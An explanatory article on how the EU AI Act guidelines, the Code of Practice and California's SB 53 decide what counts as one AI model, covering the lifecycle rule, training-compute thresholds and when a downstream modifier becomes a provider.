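# How the law decides what counts as one AI model, and when changing a model creates a new one

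## What an AI model is, and why laws have to count them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, together with a design that determines how a computer combines them with an input to produce an output. Chatbots, coding assistants and image generators all run on at least one. Several recent laws, including the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and California's SB 53 of 2025, put duties on the companies that develop advanced models, and many of those duties apply to each model separately. In the EU, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must keep technical documentation on a model, inform the companies that build products on it, and publish a summary of the content used to train it. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a public report with each new "frontier model" (one whose training took an exceptional amount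 of computation) and with each "substantially modified version" of an existing one.

A company that must provide a set of documents for each model has to know how many models it has. But developers revise their models all the time, and other companies alter finished models, so the count depends on a rule for telling one model from another. The count now matters in practice in Europe, where the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, meaning those that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, the lawyer Andreas Mätzler reported that December in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

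### Weights, architecture and the stages of training

A large AI model contains billions of numbers, which engineers call weights or parameters. A language model splits its input into tokens, pieces of text about a word long or shorter, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It multiplies these lists by the weights, layer after layer, and ends with a probability for every token that might come next. The architecture is the exact plan for these operations. It specifies which numbers to multiply together, in what order, and what to do between layers. Nearly all current language models use architectures from one family, called transformers. Running a model requires both its architecture and its weights, and the output is gibberish until training has set the weights.

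Before any training, developers gather text from across the internet and clean it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), cleaning can include deleting duplicates, filtering out harmful material and removing examples that contain dangerous knowledge. Pre-training, the long and expensive part, comes next. The model starts with random weights and predicts the next token in a stretch of real text, and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly to make the correct token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, facts, some reasoning and a good deal of programming, but it still mainly continues text.

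The developer then trains the model further, in smaller and more targeted ways, to turn it into something people can use. In fine-tuning, the developer repeats the same training procedure on selected examples, often written or labelled by people, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader (a program that checks the answer, or a second model) scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Engineers call all of this post-training. After testing the model, the developer releases it by offering access over the internet or by letting anyone download the weights, and usually starts work on an update.

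In practice, these stages often overlap, and different developers sometimes carry them out, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This makes it harder for lawmakers to fix the moment at which a model comes into being. Pre-training is the obvious choice because it is one large event that a company plans and budgets for in advance, but improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's news summary of the same report.

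### How developers make one model from another

Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it further on their own data without changing all the weights. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the modifier freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, which adjusts what the frozen weights compute. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers, an adapter might consist of two strips of 4,096 by 8, or 65,536 numbers in total. The modifier can distribute the adapters as a separate file, which does nothing until someone attaches it to the original model.

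In distillation, a developer collects the outputs of one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to imitate them. This can copy the teacher's behaviour without copying any of its weights, and the student can be much smaller and have a different architecture. Merging uses only the weights and can be done without further training. Someone takes two models with the same architecture, often fine-tuned versions of one original, and averages their weights number by number in the hope of combining their skills. In quantisation, a developer rounds a model's weights so that each takes up less memory. This changes nearly every number in the file, but users may hardly notice. A model with 3.8 billion weights takes up about 7.6 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 1.9 gigabytes at 4 bits.

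Simple tests of whether two models are the same work badly for this list. Requiring identical weights would make every quantised copy a new model, while requiring descent from the same weights would make a distilled student a different model from its teacher. Comparing behaviour is closer to what a regulator cares about, but behaviour has to be measured, and a fine-tuned model can differ from its original in one dangerous respect while matching it in everything else. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act, give distillation, quantisation and merging as examples of techniques that make it hard to tell one model from another.

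### Training compute

Regulators have mostly resorted to measuring training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written FLOP (for floating-point operations). The EU sets a threshold at 10^25 operations and California sets one at 10^26. The European Commission concedes that training compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but it is practical because it combines the size of the model and the amount of training data into one figure, which a developer can estimate before training starts.

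For many large language models the estimate takes one line:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is roughly the number of operations that training performs per weight for each token. Processing a token takes two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Training then runs the calculation backwards to find out how much each weight contributed to the error, which takes about four more. The formula assumes that every token passes through every weight, so it gives too high a figure for models that send each token through only some of their weights, unless P counts only the weights in use.

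In an annex to its guidelines the European Commission works through the case of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

A developer may instead estimate compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The annex gives the example of an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. With chips that peak at 300 trillion operations per second and run at half that speed, the total is about 10^23 operations. The developer may use either method if it believes the result is accurate to within 30%.

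The same formula illustrates how small most modifications are. Fine-tuning all the weights of the 3.8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, a fairly generous amount of text, would take about one 33,000th of the compute used in the original training. P is the same in both calculations, so the ratio depends only on the number of tokens. To use even a tenth of the original compute, the modifier would need 330 billion tokens.

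The total depends partly on choices about what to count. To decide whether a model is among the most advanced, the European Commission wants developers to add up all the compute that contributed to its capabilities. If a developer has a model write 100 practice examples and keeps the best 10, the total includes the compute used for all 100, unless the data are public. A developer who merges two models must include the compute used to train both. The total excludes compute used for safety tests, for failed experiments that only taught the staff something, and for training a teacher model. A distilled student model can therefore have a small official total even though much of its ability comes from a teacher with a very large one.

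### Where the model ends and the system begins

People use an AI model as part of a product that also has a chat window, safety filters, perhaps a search tool, and a system prompt (standing instructions that the company places ahead of every conversation). The AI Act calls the whole product an AI system. Under recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the head of the act, models are essential components of systems but become systems only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The European Commission says that AI agents, programs that take actions on a user's behalf, will typically count as systems that contain a general-purpose model, because they usually have some kind of interface.

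The line between a model and an app built on it matters because different companies often make the two. A Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app that ran on another company's model, over the app's sexual content. The court relied on the prompts and settings the developers had chosen.

The legal definitions are surprisingly thin, given how much depends on the distinction. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched three academic databases for papers that discuss what "AI model" and "AI system" mean, screened 896 and kept 37. They also manually reviewed more than 80 official, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model", with some double counting in both figures. Many of the "model" definitions described a model only as part of a system, or defined a special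 kind of model without defining the general term. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, for example, begins with the words "an AI model", which the Act does not clearly define.

Most of the official definitions go back to the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries whose AI principles many governments have drawn on. Sun and colleagues found that the OECD's own usage changed. In 2019 it described a model as a representation of the world outside the system, something like a map that the system consults. By 2024 it described a model as the core component that produces the outputs, though the same document also used the word in several other senses. The older meaning fits today's chatbots poorly. A freshly pre-trained language model can pass as a model of its training text. Fine-tuning turns it into a better assistant that represents that text less accurately, yet nobody thinks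 it has become less of a model. The OECD also stated that its definition of an AI system deliberately leaves liability aside, but European lawmakers then adapted this vocabulary for a statute meant to allocate duties.

California's SB 53, as its text appears in AGORA, defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an engineered or machine-based *system* that infers from its input how to generate outputs. This is nearly the EU's definition of an AI system. Read literally, a chatbot with its filters and prompt could count as one model under California law but as a system containing a model under EU law. The difference probably has limited effect, because California's duties depend on training compute, which is used to produce the weights.

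Sun and colleagues propose something narrower for present-day neural networks. A model, in their definition, is the trained parameters and their architecture, where architecture means the full specification that a computer needs to run them. A system is one or more models plus an interface and the configuration that connects the parts. They then sort the usual components:

| Component | Part of the model? |
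| --- | --- |
| Weights | Yes |
| LoRA adapter | Yes |
| System prompt | No |
| Temperature (a setting for how random the output is) | No |
| Database that the system searches for material | No |
| Input and output filters | In some cases, if they contain trained parameters |

The definition works least well for filters. Many filters are themselves small trained models, and the "trained parameters" test alone doesn't settle whether such a filter is part of the main model or a separate one. Company usage helps little. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and switched to "system cards" with GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro covers safety filtering at the product level. Still, outsiders can apply the definition, and it provides a rough but usable test, under which a new adapter changes the model but a new system prompt does not.

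Sun and colleagues expressly leave open how large a change must be to create a different model. For instance, they ask whether a developer creates one by keeping every weight and changing only the activation functions, the fixed formulas a network applies between its multiplications.

### One developer's versions and another company's changes

Any law that puts duties on model developers has to settle what counts as one model and when a change creates a new one. Suppose a company releases a model in January, trains it further, and releases the result in June. If the law counts these as two models, the company must produce a new set of documents, and perhaps run new safety tests, for every update, however slight. If the law counts them as one, the January documents may end up covering a model that can do things nobody tested for in January, unless the law also requires the company to keep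 them up to date.

Suppose a second company downloads the June model, fine-tunes it and sells it under its own name. Does that company become responsible for the result as if it had developed the model itself? If every change made a company responsible in this way, a small firm that adjusted a model's tone of voice would have to account for training data it has never seen. But if no change did, either the original developer would have to answer for work it did not do or know about, or nobody would.

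## The EU AI Act when one developer releases successive versions

When a company revises its own model, the European Commission treats the old and new versions as one model if both come from the same pre-training run. The company must keep its documentation current and continue assessing the model's risks. The Commission settled on this rule in July 2025. Three months earlier, its AI Office had proposed that a large enough update would create a new model.

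The AI Act itself contains no test for when a new version counts as a new model. The closest it comes is the statement in recital 97 that general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", which doesn't specify how much modification this takes or who must do it.

### The draft of April 2025

The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*, a working draft from April 2025, treated each new large pre-training run by a developer as creating a "distinct model". If the developer instead trained an existing model further, the result was usually only a new "version" of that model, but it counted as a distinct model if the further training used enough compute.

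The AI Office needed two thresholds because the AI Act has two tiers of duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must produce documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models, those with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce that risk. The AI Office set each threshold at a third of the compute at which a model is presumed to enter that tier. At the time, it proposed to presume that a text or image model was general-purpose if its training took more than 10^22 operations, so the lower threshold was about 3 × 10^21. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, so the higher threshold was about 3 × 10^24. If an update used more compute than that, the AI Office would presume that it had significantly changed the model's systemic risk.

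An update that fell between the two figures, such as further training with 10^23 operations, would have counted as a new model for documentation but as the old model for the risk assessment. The developer would therefore have owed a new set of documentation.

The thresholds were also fixed amounts of compute. If a developer had pre-trained a model with 10^26 operations, an update using little more than 3% of that compute would have passed the higher threshold. As training runs grew, routine updates would probably have passed the thresholds more often.

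### The rule of July 2025

The AI Office had warned that this part of the draft, particularly the focus on pre-training, was especially likely to change. The European Commission's final guidelines kept that focus but dropped the thresholds. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run. Anything the developer does to the model after that, or has someone else do on its behalf, is part of the same lifecycle and does not create a new model, whether before or after release.

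| What the developer does | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carries out another large pre-training run | Distinct model | New model |
| Trains an existing model further with 5 × 10^24 operations | Distinct model (by presumption, for the systemic-risk duties) | Same model |
| Trains it further with 10^23 operations | Distinct model for documentation, version for the systemic-risk duties | Same model |
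| Trains it further with 10^21 operations | Version | Same model |

The Commission reads the word "model" broadly because techniques such as distillation and merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. It defines the large pre-training run, without a numerical threshold, as the foundational run that uses a large amount of data to build a model's general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs may come before it, and fine-tuning may follow.

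If a different company modifies the model, the Commission applies a separate test, based on a third of the original training compute. The Commission introduced this distinction between the original developer and other companies; recital 97 does not specify who does the modifying. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so for now a developer can plan on the lifecycle rule.

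### What the developer owes for each model

The developer keeps technical documentation for each model, and the European Commission expects it to be kept up to date throughout the model's lifecycle. So the company revises the January file for the June release. The draft would also have required an update for a new version, so the two schemes differ mainly for large updates, where the draft called for a separate file.

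Similarly, the developer publishes a summary of training data for each model. The Commission left the question of when the developer must update that summary to a separate template. In contrast, one copyright policy can cover all of a company's models.

For models with systemic risk, the developer has to assess and reduce the risks continuously. The Commission suggests combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. This is how it deals with tests becoming outdated when successive versions count as the same model.

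The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 operations, or of it becoming clear that it will. The Commission wants companies to estimate the total before pre-training starts. If the estimate falls short of the threshold, they have to keep counting for the rest of the model's lifecycle. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, adds 10^24 of reinforcement learning and releases it. Two later updates add a total of 1.5 × 10^24. The total is now 1.05 × 10^25, and the systemic-risk duties apply to a model that has been on sale for months. Counting compute used after release fits the Act a little awkwardly, because recital 111 describes the relevant compute as what goes into improving the model "prior to deployment".

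A developer that has notified the Commission of a model should not have to notify it again of an upgrade, because the upgrade is the same model. But a developer that has persuaded the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk, despite its compute, must notify again if the facts behind that decision change substantially.

### Distilled models, reinforcement learning and product names

Many developers sell a large model alongside a smaller, distilled one. Suppose the small model starts from random weights and is trained on trillions of tokens generated by the large one. This looks like a separate pre-training run, because it uses a great deal of data and builds the small model's general capabilities. The small model would then be new. But the Commission gave distillation as one of its reasons for reading "model" broadly, and one could see the small model as further development of the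 large one.

The guidelines don't settle whether a student is the same model as its teacher. Their annex says that the rule leaving the teacher's training out of the student's compute total applies whether or not the "parent model coincides with the concerned model". So the Commission evidently thinks that teacher and student can sometimes be the same model, though it may only have had in mind a model that learns from its own earlier outputs. A student that counts as new needs its own documents, but its official compute may fall below 10^25, in which case the presumption of systemic risk does not apply. If it counts as the same model, it shares its teacher's status. Treating the student as new seems the more natural reading when its training starts from random weights, but the less natural one when the developer has made it by cutting down the teacher's weights.

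Heavy reinforcement learning is a clearer case. The Commission expects "post-training enhancements" to follow pre-training and sets no limit on their size. If a developer pre-trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and later uses the same amount for reinforcement learning, it still has one model, even if the new release can do things that the old one could not. Under the draft, this update would have been six times the higher threshold. The final rule is defensible because the developer already has the systemic-risk duties and must reassess the model anyway, so the rule mostly spares it a second set of documents.

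Classification is harder when a developer takes existing weights and resumes pre-training on several trillion new tokens. The word "foundational" suggests a run that starts from random weights, in which case the result would be a continuation of the old model. But the definition does not require random weights, and a long enough additional run could do as much to build general capabilities as the original run did.

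Product names don't indicate how many models the Commission would count. It would count two products with different names as one model if both came from the same pre-training run. If a developer kept a product's name but replaced the underlying model with a newly pre-trained one, the Commission would count two models. Customers and outside researchers often can't tell which has happened, because companies don't always disclose which pre-training run a product came from.

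### Models released before August 2025

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but Article 111(3) of the Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for any model they placed on the EU market before the duties began to apply. The European Commission reads this extension as covering such models "throughout their entire lifecycle". Combined with the lifecycle rule, this reading has a strange result.

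Imagine that company A released a model in the EU in May 2025, trained it further with a great deal of reinforcement learning, and released the result under a new name in November 2026. The result still counts as the May 2025 model, so company A has until August 2027 to comply. Company B pre-trained a comparable model in 2026 and released it on the same day in November, so it had to comply from that day. The two products may be equally capable and risky, and the only relevant difference is when each model was pre-trained and when the first release from that pre-training run came out. If the Commission had kept the draft's thresholds, company A's upgrade could have counted as a distinct model, first placed on the market in 2026, and the extension would presumably not have covered it.

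Company A therefore has a reason to describe its upgrade as the same model, and perhaps to keep building on an old pre-training run when it would otherwise have started a new one. Normally, a developer whose upgrade counts as the same model has to keep that model's documents and risk assessments current. For these older models, the developer can put off that work even though the upgrade already counts as the same model.

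The advantage to the developer is limited. A developer cannot simply choose whether two releases count as one model, because the AI Office can investigate whether they share a pre-training run. The extension depends on the date of first release, so a model that had finished training by August 2025 but reached the market later does not get it. It also ends in August 2027, when the developer must comply for the model as it exists by then. Even then, the Commission will not require developers of these older models to retrain them, or to make them unlearn material, where that is impossible for actions already taken, where information about the training data no longer exists, or where recovering it would be a disproportionate burden. The developer must disclose and justify such gaps.

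### Updates under the Code of Practice

"Continuously" is vague for a company that changes its model every few weeks. For models with systemic risk, the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides the detail. Independent experts drafted the code, which developers can voluntarily sign as a way to show that they comply with the Act.

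Before releasing a model, a signatory carries out a full risk assessment and sends the AI Office a "Model Report". The report explains why the signatory considers the risks acceptable and describes every version that is on the market or about to be. The drafters used "version" loosely, so versions can differ in their fine-tuning, the tools they can use or their safety measures. A risk assessment must cover all the versions that together make up the model's risk, including the most advanced, the most widely used, and any with few or no safeguards. But when a signatory compares one model with another, "model" means a single version.

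The signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the risks being acceptable. The Code's examples include:

- material changes in what the model can do or tends to do, through further post-training, access to more tools or more computation at the time of use;
- material changes in how people use the model or build it into products;
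- a serious incident, or a near miss, involving this model or a similar one;
- better test methods, or other developments that cast doubt on the earlier assessment.

A developer can therefore have to provide an update even if it has not changed the model's weights. For example, connecting last year's model to a web browser, or letting it work for an hour on each answer instead of a minute, may change the risk even though engineers would consider it the same model.

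If the cause is a deliberate change that the developer intends to release, the developer must finish the new assessment and the updated report before the release. It doesn't have to repeat parts of the old assessment that still hold. It must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of approving it internally, or within 15 business days if it is acting in good faith and sends an interim version first. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if nothing about the model has changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

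That last category applies independently of the lifecycle rule. The developer picks a reference model that has been through the full process and compares the other model with it for a given risk. The developer must show that it foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about, that the other model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor differences, and that no known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards would materially increase the risk. A model that meets these conditions needs no independent outside evaluators for that risk, and its developer need not publish a summary of the Model Report. If the reference model later stops qualifying, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it had skipped.

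The test compares the risks of the two models, which need not share a pre-training run. For signatories, it therefore matters much less whether the two legally count as one model. A weaker distilled model may be legally new and still get the lighter treatment, and an upgrade that is legally the same model needs a full reassessment if it has become materially more dangerous.

These rules have two weaknesses. First, the developer itself initially judges whether a change is material. Second, any model released before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without ever having gone through the full assessment, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

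### Amendments and enforcement in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation that the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes as a set of targeted changes. An independent guide to the amendments, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, reports that the regulation postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and added two prohibited practices, but rolled back nothing already in force. The lifecycle rule is in the Commission's guidelines, not in the Act, so the Commission could change it without new legislation. The Commission reserved the right to revise or withdraw the guidelines, but in May 2026 the official page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered the July 2025 text. The Code also remains important because, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025),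 a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked for the technical standards eventually meant to take over the Code's role for general-purpose models.

Enforcement did change in 2026. In August, the AI Office gained the power to demand information, get access to models for testing, order corrective measures and impose fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

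The Commission sent its first requests for information on 24 August to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, Borak (2026) reported for the news service MLex. The requests covered safety, security and training methods, and came after several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Companies whose models carry systemic risk also got questions about their duties to assess and reduce it, according to Mätzler, who represents model providers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. The requests are a preliminary step that may lead to formal investigations, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

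The Commission has not publicly said that it is examining how developers count their models, but asking a company how it trains them is a natural way to find out which of its products share a pre-training run. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model, any of which could bring a disputed upgrade to its attention. The Commission warned in its guidelines that it will typically need more detail from developers that have not signed the Code, including about the modifications they make over a model's whole lifecycle.

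## The EU AI Act when a second company changes the model

A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties under the AI Act only if the change is significant. As a rough measure, the European Commission treats a change as significant if it used more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. The company then becomes the provider of the modified model and must document what it changed. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the company must also assess and reduce the risks of the modified model. A company that makes a smaller change normally has no duties under the Act's rules for models, though it may have duties for any AI system it builds.

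The Commission calls a company that changes another company's model a downstream modifier, unless it is acting on the original developer's behalf. When a contractor fine-tunes a model for the developer, the lifecycle rule applies and the fine-tuning does not create a new model.

### From two recitals to a fraction

Recital 97 of the Act says that modifying or fine-tuning a model may create a new one. Recital 109 adds that a person who modifies a model should have duties only for the modification, and could meet them by adding details of the change and the new training data to the existing documentation. But the Act doesn't specify what kind of change triggers these duties. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, describes the Commission as trying to fill this gap.

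The European Commission based its test on product law. Under its Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, authorities can treat a product as new after "important changes or overhauls" meant to alter its original performance, purpose or type. By analogy, the Commission considers a modifier to be a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Since companies can't easily measure any of these, the Commission added the one-third figure as an "indicative criterion".

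It is not entirely clear how strictly the "indicative" one-third threshold applies. The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment, which suggests that a modification using less compute could still count if its effects were large enough. But in its published answers to common questions, the European Commission says companies become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. *Not sure if you’ve developed a general purpose AI model or not*, an article on the news site The Stack, also presents the fraction as a firm condition. The guidelines expressly allow exceptions in both directions when assessing whether a model is general-purpose, but they contain no similar passage for modifiers. A company that used 1% of the original compute to remove a model's safeguards might be a provider under the general test, but it could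 cite the Commission's answers to argue that it isn't.

Paragraph 62 of the July 2025 text sets out the general test, paragraph 63 gives the one-third criterion, and paragraph 64 gives the substitutes for an unknown figure. Some of the document's cross-references are wrong. For example, paragraph 63 refers to paragraph 115 for the meaning of "training compute", which is in paragraph 118. BioDiritto's *European Commission* (2025), a summary from an Italian university project, describes the same test and dates the guidelines' formal enactment to November 2025.

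### The thresholds at 10^23 and 10^25

A modifier also needs to know which tier the original model belongs to, and this depends on two fixed amounts of compute.

The lower figure, 10^23 operations, comes from the guidelines. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than this and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission raised the figure from the draft's 10^22 after deciding that some of its reference models, small ones that non-commercial groups had trained purely for research, didn't represent what the Act should cover. According to The Stack, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the new figure and another 126 that might be. A model above the figure can still fall outside the rules if it can do only one kind of task, such as transcribing speech, even if its training took 10^24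 operations.

Article 51 of the Act sets the higher figure, 10^25. Above it, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore systemic risk. A provider can try to rebut the presumption with evidence such as benchmark results, but not by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still has risks that someone must keep managing. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

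### Why the threshold is relative

In the April 2025 draft, the EU AI Office applied the same fixed thresholds to modifications by others as to a developer's own updates. The threshold was about 3 × 10^21 operations, or about 3 × 10^24 for the systemic-risk duties if the original model was already in that tier.

A fixed compute threshold treats large and small models differently, because training on the same new data takes ten times as much compute for a model with ten times the parameters. The Commission gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Under the draft, someone could have trained that model on about 130 billion more tokens before passing the threshold of 3 × 10^21 operations. For a model with 38 billion parameters, the limit would have been about 13 billion tokens.

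Under the final rule, the number of parameters cancels out. If both models were originally trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, anyone who modifies either one reaches the threshold after training it on another 1.1 trillion. The Commission said it made the change so that the rule would treat models equally whatever their size. It added that the lower threshold for small models shouldn't discourage people from modifying them, because each modification also takes less compute.

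This explains why the threshold is a fraction, but not why it is a third. The European Commission expects a modification of that size to change a model enough to matter to regulators and to companies building on it, and to involve enough new data to raise copyright questions. For models with systemic risk, its further reason is that the original developer can't reasonably foresee what such a large modification will do. This seems to imply that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, at least in general terms, and cover them in its own risk assessment.

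### What counts as compute

The annex to the guidelines defines "training compute" in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it is the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. For a model with systemic risk, or when a developer is checking whether its model falls into that category, it is the cumulative total, which also includes compute used to generate private training data.

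The difference can decide whether a modifier is a provider. Suppose the original model took 2 × 10^24 operations to train. A modifier uses 5 × 10^23 to update its weights and another 4 × 10^23 to have a different model write the training examples. Under the narrower meaning, only the weight updates count, so the modification comes to 25% of the original, below the threshold. If every figure were ten times larger, the original would be in the systemic-risk tier. The operations used to write the examples would then count too, and the modification would come to 45%, above the threshold.

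This assumes that the same meaning applies to the modification and the original. The annex defines the training compute of a *model* and doesn't separately define the compute of a modification. Reinforcement learning adds to the uncertainty, because much of the compute is used to generate attempts for a grader to score. One could argue that this compute contributes directly to the weight updates, or that only the compute used in the updating step does.

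### When the modifier doesn't know the original figure

Many developers keep their training compute secret. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission uses the threshold for the original model's tier instead. For an original with systemic risk, the modifier's limit becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. For any other general-purpose model, it becomes a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

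These substitutes can be far stricter than the normal rule. If the original model was trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, a modifier that knows this figure becomes a provider when it uses more than about 1.7 × 10^26 operations to modify the model. A modifier that doesn't know the figure and can't work it out becomes a provider above 3.3 × 10^24, which is one fiftieth as much. If each used 10^25 operations for further training, or 2% of the original amount, only the modifier without the figure would owe the duties of a systemic-risk provider.

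The gap can be even wider in the lower tier. If the original model was trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, the normal limit is 3 × 10^24, which is 90 times the substitute limit.

A modifier therefore has a strong reason to find or estimate the figure. With an open-weight model, it can count the parameters and may find the number of training tokens in a technical report. With other models, it may have to rely on the original developer for the figure. Developers must include training compute in the documentation they keep for the authorities, but the Commission doesn't list it among the information they must give to companies that build on their models. Whether a customer becomes a provider can then depend on whether the original developer discloses the figure.

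Even a disclosed figure may be imprecise, because the Commission accepts estimates within 30%. If a developer reports 5 × 10^26, the true total could be between 3.5 and 6.5 × 10^26, and a third of that is about 1.2 to 2.2 × 10^26. The guidelines don't specify whether a modifier may rely on the reported number, though it would be hard to blame a company that did.

### Fine-tuning through an API

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. The customer uploads training examples through an API (a connection that lets one company's software use another's), the developer's servers run the training, and the customer gets access to the fine-tuned model.

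It isn't obvious who has modified the model here. The European Commission says in a footnote that this needs a case-by-case assessment, and that who controls the weights may be an important factor. On that basis, the developer would often count as the modifier, because the weights never leave its servers. Under the lifecycle rule, the customized version would then be part of the original model, and the developer would have to keep the documentation current, even though the customer had chosen the data.

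That result makes sense for a customer that uploads a few thousand examples of polite replies, but it makes less sense for one that designs a large training run and only rents the developer's machines. The Commission wrote only that control of the weights "may be" important, so it could still treat the second customer as the modifier.

### What the new provider owes

A company that modifies a model beyond the threshold and places the result on the EU market must produce the usual documentation, copyright policy and training summary. These only have to cover the modification, so the company doesn't have to account for the original developer's training process or data. If the company is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative in the EU.

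"Placing on the market" includes selling access to a model, building it into a chatbot or an app, and using it internally where this is essential to providing a service to others or affects people's rights. A company that modifies a model and releases the weights under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the requirements to provide documentation and appoint a representative, but not from those for a copyright policy and a training summary. It loses the exemption if it charges for access.

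The duties are much heavier when the original is a model with systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too. The modifier must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The guidelines do not limit these duties to the modification. The EU AI Office's draft explicitly required a new risk assessment of the whole modified model, using whatever information was available about the original. Assessing only the modification seems unworkable, since a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, for example, may come partly from the old training and partly from the new.

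A company that modifies a model can try to persuade the Commission that its version isn't among the most advanced models. It might have a good case if it used its compute to make the model more specialized.

Lawyers disagree about whether the modified version is a "new model". Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes the modifier as the provider of a new model, but Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) observes that the guidelines seem to avoid saying so. This could matter for models released before August 2025, whose original developers have until August 2027 to comply. If the modified version were legally the same model, a modifier might claim the extra time too. Clifford Chance instead thinks a third party that significantly changes an older model should comply from 2 August 2025, though only for its modification.

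### Several small modifications in a row

Because open-weight models are easy to pass on, one company often modifies what another has already modified. Suppose three companies do this in turn, each adding 30% to the compute of the model it received. If the original took 100 units of compute, the totals are as follows:

| Company | Compute added | Total afterwards | Share of the model it received | Share of the first model |
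| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First modifier | 30 | 130 | 30% | 30% |
| Second modifier | 39 | 169 | 30% | 39% |
| Third modifier | 50.7 | 219.7 | 30% | 51% |

The final model has had more than twice the original's training compute, but none of the three companies added more than a third of the compute already used to train the model it received. The original developer has documented only the first 100 units. If "the original model" means the model each company received, none of the three is a provider under the one-third criterion, so nobody has to document the other 119.7 units.

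The guidelines don't define "original model" for a chain like this. If it means the model that came out of the first pre-training run, the second and third companies both exceed the threshold. That reading makes the chain harder to exploit, but three companies could still each add 30 units, or 30% of the first model, and bring the total to 190 without any of them becoming a provider.

The Commission also hasn't said whether to add up the compute when one company modifies a model twice, using 20% of the original compute each time. Adding it up seems right, since otherwise a company could avoid the rule by splitting its training into stages.

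### Passing 10^25 without a new provider

A modification can also push a model past the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose the original developer used 8 × 10^24 operations and a second company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, so the Act's presumption of systemic risk should apply to the modified model. But the second company's compute is only 31% of the original, so it doesn't become a provider under the one-third criterion.

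If the original developer had done the extra training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. But the second company did the training and isn't a provider, and the original developer's own model is below the threshold, so there may be nobody to assess the more powerful model.

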